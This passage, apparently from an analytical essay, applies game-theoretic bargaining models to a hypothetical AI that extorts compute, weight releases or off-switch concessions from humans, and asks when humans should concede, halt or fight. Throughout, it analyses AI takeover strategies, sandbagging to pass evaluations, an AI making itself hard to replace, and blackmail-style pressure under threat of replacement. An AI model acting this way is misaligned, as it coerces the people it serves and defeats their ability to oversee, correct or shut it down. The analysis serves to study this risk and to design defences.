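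Some real states have fought rather than concede. Fearon mentions Finland, which fought the Soviet Union in 1939, and Chechnya, which fought Russia in 1994. He suggests that a weak state may fight to protect its reputation, because it hopes for outside help, or because its leaders' interests differ from its citizens'. Humans facing an AI could have similar reasons, although outside help is harder to imagine.

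The discounted shares that humans keep over the 30 rounds add up to exactly 6, which is what fighting was worth to them at the start. They would also get 6 if the AI were demanding something that did not affect its power. It would then demand a share of 0.2 + c(1 − δ) = 0.4 in the first round and no more after that, leaving humans with 0.6 in every round. When humans know that a concession will strengthen the AI, they concede much less in the first round, 0.02 instead of 0.20. The AI's share takes ten rounds to reach 0.4, but it keeps growing after that.

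Discounting makes the totals equal, even though humans end up with nothing in one case and 60 percent in the other. With δ at 0.9, everything after round 30 is only about 4 percent of the total value, so humans lose the part of the future they had hardly counted. If they care about their grandchildren, δ should be closer to 1. At 0.99, each slice shrinks to 0.0002 and the AI needs 3,900 rounds before humans give up. Part of that difference comes from how the model treats costs. As Powell points out, a one-time cost becomes trivial as δ approaches 1, because the total at stake grows while the cost does not. If fighting cost humans a fifth of the total value in both cases, the slices at δ = 0.99 would be 0.002 and the AI would need 300 rounds.

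An AI might also play many more rounds per year than a state could, because it could put new chips to work within hours, while a state needs years to turn conquered land into an army. But shorter rounds would barely speed up the AI's gains. If rounds become ten times shorter, each concession becomes about ten times smaller, because humans have less to gain from putting off a fight for one short round. The pace over a year depends on how much a fight would harm humans and how heavily they discount the future.

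In this example, the AI has no reason to break its promise not to attack in any round, because it gains more by making demands that humans will accept. But within one round, it would break its promise not to make new demands.

### Where the demands stop

The demands stop only at what Fearon calls a stable division, where the AI's best demand is the share it already has. Humans must then be exactly as well off living with the division forever as they would be fighting. Per round, this means that

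1 − x = 1 − p(x) − c(1 − δ)

With p(x) = x, no share satisfies the condition. Whatever share the AI holds, peace is worth 0.2 more per round to humans than fighting, so the AI can always take a little more.

The outcome changes if p(x) has a different slope. Fearon considers straight lines through the midpoint, where each side has half the resources and an even chance of winning. With slope b, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx. He calls a slope below 1 "defense dominance", because a small state can hold out against a larger one, and a slope above 1 "offense dominance".

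With a slope of 0.5, an AI that holds a share of 0.2 wins with probability 0.35. It first demands a share of 0.264, which is more than before because the AI is now stronger at any given share. Each later demand raises its share by one-eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.9, so the share approaches 0.9 without passing it. At 0.9, humans have a 30 percent chance of winning, and fighting is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to them. Keeping 0.1 forever is also worth 1, so they would fight over any further demand.

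Humans become more willing to fight as they concede, because each concession makes peace worse for them by more than it makes fighting worse. Giving up another 0.1 leaves them 0.1 worse off in every later round but lowers their chance of winning by only 0.05. At some point they would rather fight than give up more. In this case, an AI could credibly promise to stop at 0.9 but not at 0.3.

The AI's share gets as high as 90 percent because humans would lose so much by fighting. The stable division is at ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b), where c is the humans' loss from fighting. If c were 0.5 instead of 2, the AI would stop at 0.6. If c were 3, the formula would give 1.1, which is more than the whole, so the AI would end up with everything despite the gentle slope. Backup generators and manual controls that made an attack less damaging could therefore help even if no attack ever came, because they would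 lower the share at which the AI stops.

With a slope of 2, the outcome depends on the AI's starting share. If fighting again lowers humans' payoff by 2, the AI gains ground when it starts above 0.3 and loses ground when it starts below. At 0.32, the AI would win a war with probability 0.14. Humans can expect 6.6 from fighting and 6.8 from peace, so the AI can demand a little more. Each concession lowers the humans' chance of winning by twice the share they give up, which makes the next demand easier, and the AI has everything in under 60 rounds. At 0.28, the AI would win with probability only 0.06. Humans can now expect 7.4 from fighting and 7.2 from peace, so the AI has to give something back to avoid a war. That weakens it and forces it to give back more, and after about 20 rounds its share is down to 0.2.

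The AI keeps the last fifth because fighting for it would cost humans 2, which is exactly what it is worth to them. An AI that starts at 0.2 stays there for the same reason, even though it would certainly lose a fight. If fighting cost humans only 0.5, the weak AI would end up with 0.05, and an AI would have to start above 0.45 to gain ground. So with a steep slope, the side that starts ahead ends with nearly everything, but if fighting costs humans a lot, the AI can start with well under half and still count as ahead.

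For a real AI, the slope of p(x) may vary. Humans most need to avoid conceding compute in any range where self-reinforcing AI research makes the curve steep. If the curve flattens beyond that range, the demands may eventually stop, but only after the AI has passed through it.

### When humans can refuse without a fight

The example in which the AI takes everything depends heavily on who has to make the next move. In Fearon's basic game, the state making demands imposes the new division, and the other state must accept it or go to war to reverse it. Humans are in the second state's position, so they cannot refuse a demand and carry on as before.

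This method of expansion, which Schelling described during the Cold War, is called "salami tactics". The phrase comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have got his rivals to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation. The method is common. Maass cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

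An AI demanding a data centre that it does not yet control is in a weaker position, because if humans refuse, it must decide whether to carry out its threat. With p(x) = x and a share of 0.2, keeping what it has is worth 2 to the AI, and fighting is worth 2 minus the cost of fighting. Fighting would leave it worse off at this and every other share, so its threat is not credible. Since the AI is never dissatisfied, humans who can refuse without starting a war do not need to concede anything. If they can hold the AI at 0.2 forever, they get 8 instead of 6.

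Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, assumes that humans have roughly this power to refuse. One part of the analysis covers two periods, and the AI may become more capable and less dependent on humans in the second. After the first period, humans can halt the change and keep their present terms, and they do so whenever they expect the later agreement to give them less. Mohseni's model is the closest to Fearon's that deals with AI directly, but its outcome is much more cautious because halting does not mean war. If humans could halt as easily in the salami example, they would do so before conceding the first slice.

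Both situations seem possible with AI. When the AI needs a person to approve each addition to its quota, humans can stop the increase just by refusing. When it has already taken over machines or copied its weights, humans must act against it to restore the old division. Maass advises states that want to deter salami tactics to make faits accomplis hard to carry out, so that the decision to escalate stays with the aggressor. A quota that lapses unless humans renew it would serve a similar purpose, because if they let it lapse, the AI would have to start the conflict to keep the chips.

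Fearon also examined how much of his result holds under any bargaining procedure that lets either side choose to fight in every round. He looked at peaceful sequences in which a side's share only rises or only falls, and proved that if a side is dissatisfied, the sequence must move in its favour. A side that already prefers to fight would not accept a series of changes that reduced both its share and its odds of winning.

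The outcome therefore depends less on who makes the offers when the slope differs from 1. Suppose that fighting costs the AI 1 and humans 2. With a slope of 0.5, the AI is dissatisfied at shares below 0.3 and humans are dissatisfied at shares above 0.9. A peaceful sequence that starts from 0.2 must then end between 0.3 and 0.9 under any procedure. The AI gets 0.9 if it makes all the offers and 0.3 if humans do. Humans cannot hold the AI at 0.2 just by refusing to concede more, because its threat to fight is credible here.

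With a slope of 2, an AI that starts with a share just above 0.6 is dissatisfied and will end up with at least 0.9, whoever makes the offers. If it starts between 0.2 and 0.3, it will end up with no more than 0.2. From 0.3 to 0.6, neither side wants a fight, and the outcome depends on the bargaining procedure. Fearon conjectures that any division in this range would last if both sides had to agree to every change. An AI that could impose changes by itself would instead take everything. Human control over the next step therefore matters most when the two sides are fairly evenly matched, since refusing further concessions leads to war once the AI is well ahead on a steep curve.

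### Hidden strength and unequal patience

In Fearon's model, both sides know p(x) and understand how the whole sequence will end, so humans concede knowingly. In practice, they would probably be unsure how strong the AI was and how much it wanted.

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, studies a declining state, with 1930s Britain in mind, that does not know whether its rival's aims are limited. If they are limited, the declining state would rather concede than fight. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and do so early, before it gets weaker. Standing firm early lets it fight from a stronger position but risks an unnecessary war. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions. Humans who are uncertain about an AI's aims might still make small concessions, and could eventually have to fight anyway, with worse odds than if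 they had fought earlier.

Maass's model of salami tactics includes a similar uncertainty and also allows retaliation short of war. The defender retaliates if the harm to itself would be less than the value of everything it expects to save, including later slices, multiplied by the chance that retaliation works. Suppose a slice is worth 1 to humans, they expect later slices worth another 4, and retaliation has an even chance of working. They should then be willing to accept up to 2.5 in harm to try to reverse a loss of 1. If they believed that this slice was the last, they would accept only 0.5. An AI that intends to ask again therefore has a strong incentive to persuade humans that it will not. Forms of retaliation that do humans little harm, such as slowing the AI's access to chips, matter because humans can credibly threaten to use them over a small slice.

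An AI's capability may be as hard to judge as its aims. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has reason to hide its ability during testing, whether or not it is aligned with humans. This holds as long as highly capable AIs are not too common and the AI loses little by hiding compared with the benefit it expects from continuing to operate. The tests would then miss the highly capable AIs that humans needed them to detect.

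Hiding strength can also hurt an extortionist, though. In the example where p(x) = x, an AI that holds 0.4 has a 0.4 chance of winning. Suppose it has hidden enough ability that humans put the chance at 0.3, and that they will underrate it by the same amount in the next round. They think fighting is worth 5 when it is really worth 4. They will accept a demand of 0.41 but not 0.42, so the AI's slice is half as thick as it would be if they knew its strength. If they underrate it by 0.2, it can get nothing. If it misjudges what they believe and demands 0.42, they will fight a war that neither side would have chosen with full information. An AI that had passed its evaluations by sandbagging would at some point have to show what it could do, and humans would then have reason to regret their earlier concessions.

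Fearon also assumes that the two sides discount the future equally. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that the no-war result can fail if one side is more patient than the other. Suppose the slope is again 0.5 and the AI starts at 0.2, with fighting costing it 1. If both sides use a δ of 0.9, the AI can expect 5.5 from peaceful demands and 2.5 from a fight. If humans instead use 0.99, while the AI's δ and the one-time costs stay the same, humans care so much about the future that the AI's first slice shrinks from 0.064 to about 0.003. Peace is then worth only 2.3 to the AI, so it fights.

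War is more likely when the human side is patient and the AI is in a hurry. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon would be in a hurry, as the models in the blackmail tests were when they had until five o'clock. A patient AI facing politicians who think no further than the next election would be less likely to start a war, but it would win larger concessions at each step. Chadefaux adds that peaceful bargaining can also break down when there are more than two parties, as there would be if several governments were dealing with several AIs.

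Attitudes to risk could also overturn the result. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and he thinks this assumption is safe for states because their leaders want above all to survive. That argument is weaker for an AI, because one that saw little value in anything short of total control might prefer a war it would probably lose to a comfortable peace.

### When the slices cannot be thin

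Peace also depends on the AI being able to demand exactly as much as humans will accept. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, similarly find that a continuous stream of payments appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum. Humans can hand over compute in very small amounts, unlike a copy of the weights.

Thicker slices can be better for humans than thin ones. In the earlier example with p(x) = x, if the AI can only take shares in units of 0.05, it moves from 0.20 to 0.25 and then stops. At 0.25, fighting is worth 5.5 to humans. Letting the AI have 0.30 would weaken them enough that it could go straight to 0.50 in the next round, and the whole sequence would be worth only 5.2 to them. Their threat to fight over that next unit is therefore credible, so the AI does not ask for it. Humans end up with 0.75 in every round, worth 7.5 in total, where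 thin slices would have left them with 6.

This works because the AI in the example is content with its current position. But Fearon finds that if concessions come in fixed units and both sides are patient enough, humans will refuse even the smallest one, and a dissatisfied AI will then go to war. The more weight humans put on the future, the smaller the unit they would fight over, because the loss of bargaining power lasts through every later round.

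## When one concession moves power by a large step

Some concessions, such as a copy of the weights, can't be divided, so humans must judge the whole jump in the AI's power at once. Powell worked out how large a jump must be before two rivals fight a war both would prefer to avoid. His condition applies to the grid case with little change, but whether a given jump is large enough depends heavily on who sets the terms afterward.

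### The jump that rules out a deal

Suppose the AI would win with probability p if humans fought it today, and with a higher probability p′ from the next round on. As before, fighting destroys a fraction d of everything, and holding everything forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

To stop humans from fighting today, the AI has to offer them at least as much as they could expect from a fight. It can let them have everything in the present round, which is worth 1. Its promises about later rounds are worth less. From the next round on, it could get p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to live on less than that. The most it can credibly offer is therefore

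1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ)]

The least humans will take is what they can expect from fighting today:

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

Humans fight if the least they will take is more than the most the AI can offer. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Powell's condition for this case:

δp′(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d

The left side is the growth in the AI's value of fighting from one round to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus. Conflict follows when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, the condition becomes

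p′ − p > d/(1 − d)

If fighting destroys a fifth of everything (d = 0.2), a concession leads to a fight only if it raises the AI's chance of winning by more than 0.25. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 can therefore be peaceful, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 cannot. With δ = 0.99, everything is worth 100 in total, and fighting today is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 to humans. If the AI's chance rises to 0.5, it can later get 40 by fighting, so it can credibly leave humans 1 + 0.99 × 60, or about 60, and humans do better to concede. If its chance rises to 0.6, it can later get 48, so the most it can credibly leave humans is about 52.5, and they would rather fight today.

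Less patient humans might allow the same jump from 0.3 to 0.6. At δ = 0.9, fighting is worth 5.6 to them and the AI can credibly offer 5.68, so the jump no longer rules out a deal. One good round now makes up for more of the later loss. Once δ passes about 0.92, the jump rules out a deal again.

If fighting would destroy at least half of everything, d/(1 − d) is at least 1. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so no jump is large enough to satisfy the condition. With d = 0.6, for example, humans with a 0.7 chance of winning can expect only 0.28 per round from a fight. Even if the AI's chance of winning jumped to 0.9, it would get only 0.36 by fighting, so humans could give it that much and keep 0.64. Humans therefore do better by yielding, provided that they can hold the AI to that share afterwards.

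### Who sets the terms

That proviso matters because Powell's condition identifies only the jumps that make conflict certain. Smaller jumps allow a peaceful deal but don't guarantee one. In the example with d = 0.6, suppose the AI makes every demand after the jump. It will leave humans only what they could get by fighting, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Humans who expect this will fight today, when fighting gets them 0.28.

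Fearon examined this kind of bargaining when p(x) has a break in it. His example is two states with a river halfway between their capitals. As long as each holds its own bank, both can defend themselves, but a state that gets across the river can quickly conquer the other. Suppose the western state holds half the land and would win a war fought from the river with probability 0.6. It expects more from fighting than from keeping its half, though it might settle for 55 percent. But any land on the far bank would raise its chance of winning to 1, and it could then take the rest. The eastern state therefore prefers to fight now, with a 0.4 chance of winning, than to concede that land.

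Fearon found that a jump of any size can lead to war in this way if the states are patient enough. Powell thought this result would be important if it held up, because rivers and mountains must create small jumps all over the world. But he traced it to Fearon's assumption that war has a one-time cost. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of everything, it stays costly however patient the states are, and only a jump above d/(1 − d) is sure to cause war.

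Powell's appendix narrows the disagreement by showing that his threshold of d/(1 − d) applies when the side making concessions also makes the offers. When the dissatisfied side makes the offers, as in Fearon's game, any jump in power is enough to cause war between sufficiently patient states, even if war destroys a fixed fraction of everything. An AI that extorts concessions is much closer to the second case. Suppose it holds a share of 0.20 and is dissatisfied because fighting is worth 0.24 to it. If δ is 0.99, d is 0.2 and the AI will make all later demands, humans will fight rather than make a concession that raises the AI's chance of winning from 0.300 to 0.304.

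Powell works out only the two extremes, but explains that a side with more bargaining power can absorb a larger loss of strength. Between those extremes, if humans get a fraction s of the surplus after the jump, they can tolerate a jump of up to s × d/(1 − d). The table gives the largest tolerable jump for very patient sides.

| Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Humans make every later offer | The two sides split the surplus evenly | The AI makes every later demand |
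|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | None |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.50 | None |
| 0.6 | Any | 0.75 | None |

The last column shows how much depends on whether the AI refrains from making new demands. Even if the AI would not want to attack after the jump in power, humans will fight beforehand if they expect it to take the whole surplus. If the AI is satisfied with its present share, it has no reason to carry out its threat, so humans can refuse without having to fight. The table matters when the AI is dissatisfied and humans have to choose between conceding and fighting.

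### Releasing the weights or giving up the off-switch

In the earlier example with unequal losses, releasing the weights raised both the AI's chance of winning and the human loss from fighting, each from 0.30 to 0.45. The AI's loss stayed at 0.05.

With unequal losses, the jump needed to rule out a deal is the AI's loss in a later fight plus the humans' loss in a fight now, which is 0.35 here. A jump of 0.15 is well below that. If humans could set the terms after the release, they would give the AI 0.40 and keep 0.60, more than the 0.40 they can expect from fighting now. But if the AI set the terms, it could take 0.90, leaving humans 0.10. An even split of the surplus would leave humans with 0.35, still too little. They would need to keep at least 60 percent of the surplus for the release to be worth accepting.

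They would find that hard, because an AI with a copy of its own weights can take machines and leave humans to decide whether to start a fight over them.

An off-switch creates a jump in power even when nobody concedes anything. Powell points out that a side with a first-strike advantage shifts power to its rival every time it talks instead of attacking, because the rival may then strike first. In the earlier off-switch example, the AI won with probability 0.5 if it attacked first and 0.1 if humans did. This gap of 0.4 has the same effect as a jump of 0.4. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, peace requires a gap of no more than 0.25.

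Suppose humans in this position give up the switch for good and the AI's chance of winning becomes 0.5. Even if they make all the later offers, they will keep 0.60, whereas using the switch today would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so they should use it. But if shutting down the AI would destroy 30 percent of everything, using the switch would be worth 0.63, and giving it up could leave them with 0.65. A society whose hospitals and banks cannot run without the AI therefore has more reason to give up the switch, and an AI that wanted this concession would have reason to make itself hard to replace first.

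### When the AI grows stronger anyway

The analysis so far assumes that the AI gains power only from human concessions. If it can also grow stronger in other ways, refusing a demand does not stop the shift in power, and humans have to choose between acting now and bargaining later from a weaker position.

Powell's condition is the same whether a concession or the AI's growth causes the jump in power, but the conflict starts differently. When a concession would cause the jump, the danger comes from a dissatisfied AI whose demand humans refuse. When growth causes it, humans may attack an AI that is content with what it has, because of what it will be able to demand later. Political scientists call this preventive war.

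Growth also affects how much humans can safely concede. Suppose that d = 0.2, the AI's power will rise from 0.3 to 0.5 whatever happens, and a data centre would add another 0.1. Neither shift alone reaches the 0.25 threshold, but together they total 0.3. If humans can refuse without a fight and set the later terms, they get 0.60 per round by waiting, 0.56 by fighting now and 0.52 by conceding, so they should refuse the data centre and bargain later. If growth alone would take the AI to 0.7, waiting would leave humans with only 0.44. They should then fight now, and the data centre would hardly affect the decision.

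The speed of growth matters too. Suppose the AI's power rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in equal steps over several rounds, and δ is 0.99. An AI that knew it was getting stronger would be willing to leave humans everything until it reached full strength, and 0.52 per round after that. Humans prefer this to fighting at once only if the rise takes at least nine rounds. A delay doesn't help if the whole rise comes in one jump that both sides foresee, because humans could wait and attack just before it.

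Goldstein bases his case for large outside growth partly on evidence that a model's accuracy improves predictably with each tenfold increase in data or computing power. He thinks the growth could also be fast, because some abilities appear suddenly in larger models and because self-improvement could become a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

Political scientists have often linked sudden shifts in power to war. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was about to finish its railway across Siberia, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach a settlement, and its leaders may take the speed as a sign of how far behind they will end up.

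The case for rapid growth has become stronger since Goldstein collected his evidence, most of which dates from 2017 to 2024. The case that greater capability brings greater power is weaker. A model that makes fewer errors in predicting text does not win conflicts at a correspondingly higher rate, and a sudden gain on one test may add little to p. The historical cases are also weak evidence of how often large shifts lead to war, because scholars picked them for the conflict that followed. The Soviet Union, for example, built a large nuclear force without the United States starting a war over it, though President Eisenhower had considered one. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

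Eisenhower's main worry was the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely, and Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything but the two sides have to spend more than a fifth in every round to deter each other, at least one side prefers to fight. Humans could reach that point with an AI whose strength had stopped growing, if guarding against it required enough duplicate power stations, isolated networks and round-the-clock monitoring.

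A human government could also fight when a deal would be better for its citizens. Powell shows this with two factions, one in power. Suppose the governing party controls 80 percent of whatever the country keeps and the opposition gets the rest. The government has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if it gives in to the AI, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the country gains from any deal that leaves it more than 0.56. The government will accept only a deal that leaves at least 0.83, but the AI will not let humans keep more than 0.76, so the government fights.

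Either side may strike first. Goldstein notes that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike before it comes. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace and mutual attack can both be stable outcomes, depending on what each side expects of the other. Once the AI has no net reason to avoid a confrontation, only conflict is stable. As the AI grows more powerful, peace becomes harder to sustain because each side knows that humans have a reason to act early.

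### Halting the growth

Humans have a better option than preventive war if they can stop the AI's growth without a fight, as they can in Mohseni's two-period model.

Under the commitment result in Mohseni's paper, if humans would halt the AI's development at one level of its independence, bargaining power and ability to hurt them, they would also halt it at any higher level. The proof raises these three quantities one at a time and uses an earlier result that no such increase can enlarge the human share.

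The other part concerns inefficient halts, which Mohseni defines as those where some later division would have left both sides at least as well off and one of them better off. An AI that could bind itself in advance would promise such a division whenever one existed, because it would gain from avoiding the halt, so only efficient halts would remain. Without a binding promise, humans may stop a development that could have benefited everyone.

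When an AI cannot commit to how it will divide resources later, the waste can be very large. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold and humans also become able to do more with the same resources. With these parameters, an AI with no concern for humans would agree to leave them about 62 percent of all resources in the first period. In the second, 19 percent would make them just as well off, so both sides would gain if the AI could commit to leaving them a quarter.

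Mohseni tested 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and humans halted inefficiently in 65 percent of them. The share rose to 86 percent when the AI cared a good deal about humans, because humans then had better terms to protect, and fell to zero only when the AI was almost perfectly aligned. These percentages depend on the chosen parameters, so they don't show how likely an inefficient halt is.

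In Mohseni's model, the AI cannot respond to a halt by attacking. An extortionist might, but Powell's model suggests when it would not. Suppose humans can freeze the AI's chance of winning at 0.3. Fighting the freeze would be worth 0.24 to the AI, so it has no reason to fight if it holds at least that share. Humans would keep up to 0.76, compared with 0.56 from a preventive war. They should therefore be willing to concede enough to satisfy a dissatisfied AI at its present strength, as long as the concession does not add to that strength and they can make the halt last.

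A halt also has to cover everything that makes the AI stronger. Stopping one training run would do little if the AI could benefit from research elsewhere, and a country that halted alone might worry that a rival would not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with preventive conflict between countries over powerful AI, suggests that countries may be able to adopt stronger restraints by agreement than any one of them could alone. Releasing the weights or giving up the off-switch would make a halt much harder to enforce, so either concession harms humans beyond its immediate effect on p.

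### A laboratory test

Nobody can observe humans bargaining with an AI that is about to become stronger, but people have played this bargaining game with each other. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested whether players who expect a longer relationship are more likely to fight at the start. Many political scientists would predict that they are less likely to, since people often cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again.

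Two players divided a prize worth 1 in each round. Player A made an offer, and player B accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, both paid 0.2 and a computer drew a winner, who received the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the draw was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which served as δ and was 0.3 for one group of 36 people and 0.7 for another. The players went through a series of different opponents twice and earned a dollar for each point in one of the two series.

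A is like an AI with outside growth, and B is like humans who can still win. When δ is 0.7, Fearon's theory predicts that B will reject every first offer, because even the whole prize would not make up for B's weaker position later. When δ is 0.3, it predicts that A will offer 0.73 and B will accept.

In the second series, players rejected 63 percent of first-round offers when δ was 0.7 and 51 percent when it was 0.3, a difference that could fairly easily have arisen by chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which players rejected 61 percent when δ was 0.7 and 35 percent when it was 0.3. Patience had the predicted effect, but the players were far from the theory's all-or-nothing behaviour. With δ at 0.3, they still rejected about a third of these larger offers, and the average offer was only 0.63.

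The predicted difference between the two groups grew with practice. In the first series, they rejected almost the same share of all offers, 54 and 55 percent. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 version with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Students who had heard the lecture rejected first offers slightly more often, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the lecture had an effect.

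The experiment supports the view that people can anticipate a commitment problem and will pay to avoid it. It is weaker evidence of how a government would behave, because its players were students who had a few dollars at stake and knew the exact odds. Neither player could stop the growth in power, so the experiment also did not test whether people refuse a concession because it would strengthen the other side.

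### Munich and an opponent with unknown aims

The players in Tingley's game knew what each other wanted, but Britain and France did not know what Hitler wanted when they let him take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Powell counts Czechoslovakia among the prizes that are themselves a source of military power, and Munich is the best-known case of a concession that strengthened the side making threats.

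The usual explanation based on uncertainty is that Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler, hoping to find the smallest one that would satisfy him. Powell accepts that uncertainty explains much of this. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior British Foreign Office official thought it might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions.

Uncertainty explains less well why the concessions stopped, since Britain grew more willing to fight as Hitler's aims became clearer. The change came after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell concludes that Britain had identified an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

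A rival explanation is that the uncertainty was on the German side. Britain had backed down before, and Hitler may have invaded Poland because he expected it to do so again. There is good evidence for this. On 25 August 1939 he ordered an attack for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected that Britain and France would not strike.

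Powell grants that Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would fight. He thinks this uncertainty affected the timing of the war more than whether it happened. Hitler had told his commanders in May that Germany should prepare for a showdown with Britain and would finish arming for it in 1943 or 1944. In the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain after it had plainly decided not to give in. Powell acknowledges that he is judging what would have happened otherwise, but doubts about British resolve do not easily explain the events of 1940.

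Humans who are unsure what an AI wants could also use concessions as a test, but a concession that shifts power by a large step is a poor test. Suppose that p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and humans are very patient. The AI may have limited aims and be content with 0.24 forever, or it may take as much as it can. If humans concede something that raises its chance of winning to 0.6, they keep 0.76 if its aims are limited and 0.32 if they are not. Fighting now is worth 0.56 to humans, so they should concede only if they think the chance of limited aims is above 55 percent. If the concession raises the AI's chance of winning to only 0.35, humans keep 0.52 in the worse case, and a 17 percent chance of limited aims is enough. Humans therefore need to be more confident that an AI's aims are limited before they release its weights than before they give it a small quota of compute.

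A test of this kind also gives the AI information about humans. Hitler concluded from Britain's acceptance of the March occupation that Britain would give way over Poland as well. An AI that has just received a data centre might likewise conclude that humans will give way again, and make a demand that they will fight over. If humans intend to refuse the next demand, they need to convince the AI that they will before they grant the first one.

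## What could keep a stronger AI to its word

Suppose humans have given in. They have handed over the data centre or released the weights, and the AI's chance of winning a conflict has risen to a new level, p′. The AI has promised not to attack, and no court can hold it to that. If its power has now stopped changing and peace gives it a steady share of everything, it has a reason to keep the promise as long as

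share ≥ p′(1 − d)

The right side is the AI's new value of fighting, with d still the fraction that fighting destroys. The table takes d as 0.2.

| AI's chance of winning (p′) | Least the AI must have | Most humans can keep | What humans could get by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Even an AI certain to win would do at least as well by accepting 80 percent as by fighting for everything and destroying a fifth of it. But this only gives the AI a reason not to attack. If it sets the terms, it can push humans down to the amounts in the last column and still keep its promise not to attack them.

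In the bottom row, humans might keep a fifth entirely because of the damage a war would do. If the AI could take over while destroying only 2 percent of everything, humans could keep no more than 0.02. The damage also has to fall on the AI. When each side's losses are counted separately, an AI that has a 0.9 chance of winning and would lose 0.05 needs a share of 0.85, however much humans would lose, so a war that destroyed cities but spared the data centres would do little to deter it.

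As the AI grows, the same ability to hurt it matters less. Mohseni measures the AI's cost of conflict as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources. If humans could destroy 100 data centres, they would threaten a tenth of the AI's data centres when it had 1,000, but only a hundredth when it had 10,000.

### Paying once and paying continually

If humans pay a lump sum, the AI keeps the money whether or not it then attacks. Schwarz and Sonin conclude that a single payment can buy peace only if it makes war much less profitable for the recipient. They mention a legend in which the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him less reason to conquer the city. A payment in compute instead makes war more profitable for the AI, because it raises p′.

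A data centre stays useful for years, so conceding one is not quite like handing over a lump sum. But the data centre restrains the AI only if the AI could lose it by attacking, so humans must still run the machines.

Future concessions restrain the AI better, because it forfeits them by attacking. They can keep the peace if they are worth at least as much to the AI as a war and harm humans less than a war would. The AI must also be willing to attack if humans withhold the concessions. Schwarz and Sonin point to the Mongols, who used the threat of war to collect modest but regular tribute from most of their empire with fairly small forces.

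They also show that a stream of payments can prevent war even when each payment makes the aggressor stronger, as long as both sides are risk-neutral (an extra unit is worth the same to them whether they have a lot or a little). In one example, an aggressor that receives no payments could win an income of 1 a year by going to war, and one that receives c a year could win 1 + c/(c + 1). The victim can start by paying almost nothing. The aggressor waits because the payments are rising and each increase would make a later war more profitable. The payments level off at about 1.62 a year, where the aggressor would get the same income from war as from peace.

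Over the whole period, these concessions are worth exactly what an immediate war would have been worth to the aggressor, so the victim keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. The aggressor can't credibly threaten war to get more, because attacking would leave it worse off than accepting any offer that exceeds what a war would bring. An AI in this position keeps its promise not to attack, but the stronger it is, the more the victim has to concede.

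The payments must have no known last date. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener that can commit neither to carrying out its threat if the victim refuses nor to holding back if the victim pays. Suppose an AI would benefit from carrying out its threat, and a government agrees to make ten yearly payments. After the tenth, the AI has no further payment to wait for, so it attacks. The government foresees this and does not make the tenth payment, which removes the AI's reason to hold back after the ninth. The same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, so the government pays nothing and the AI attacks. With no fixed end, Shavell and Spier find that the victim can prevent the attack by paying indefinitely, because the threatener always expects another payment. An AI that knows when its developer will replace it faces a fixed end, unless its replacement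 would collect the payments and it cares about that.

Peace can also fail if the sides are risk-averse, so that each further loss hurts more than the one before. Giving up a tenth of one's resources is much harder when it is the last tenth. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, war would always bring the aggressor 2 more than it currently receives. To avoid war, the victim has to raise its payments by about 0.64 every period, forever. The pain of paying nearly doubles each period, while the victim discounts the future by only a tenth per period, so it prefers to fight at once.

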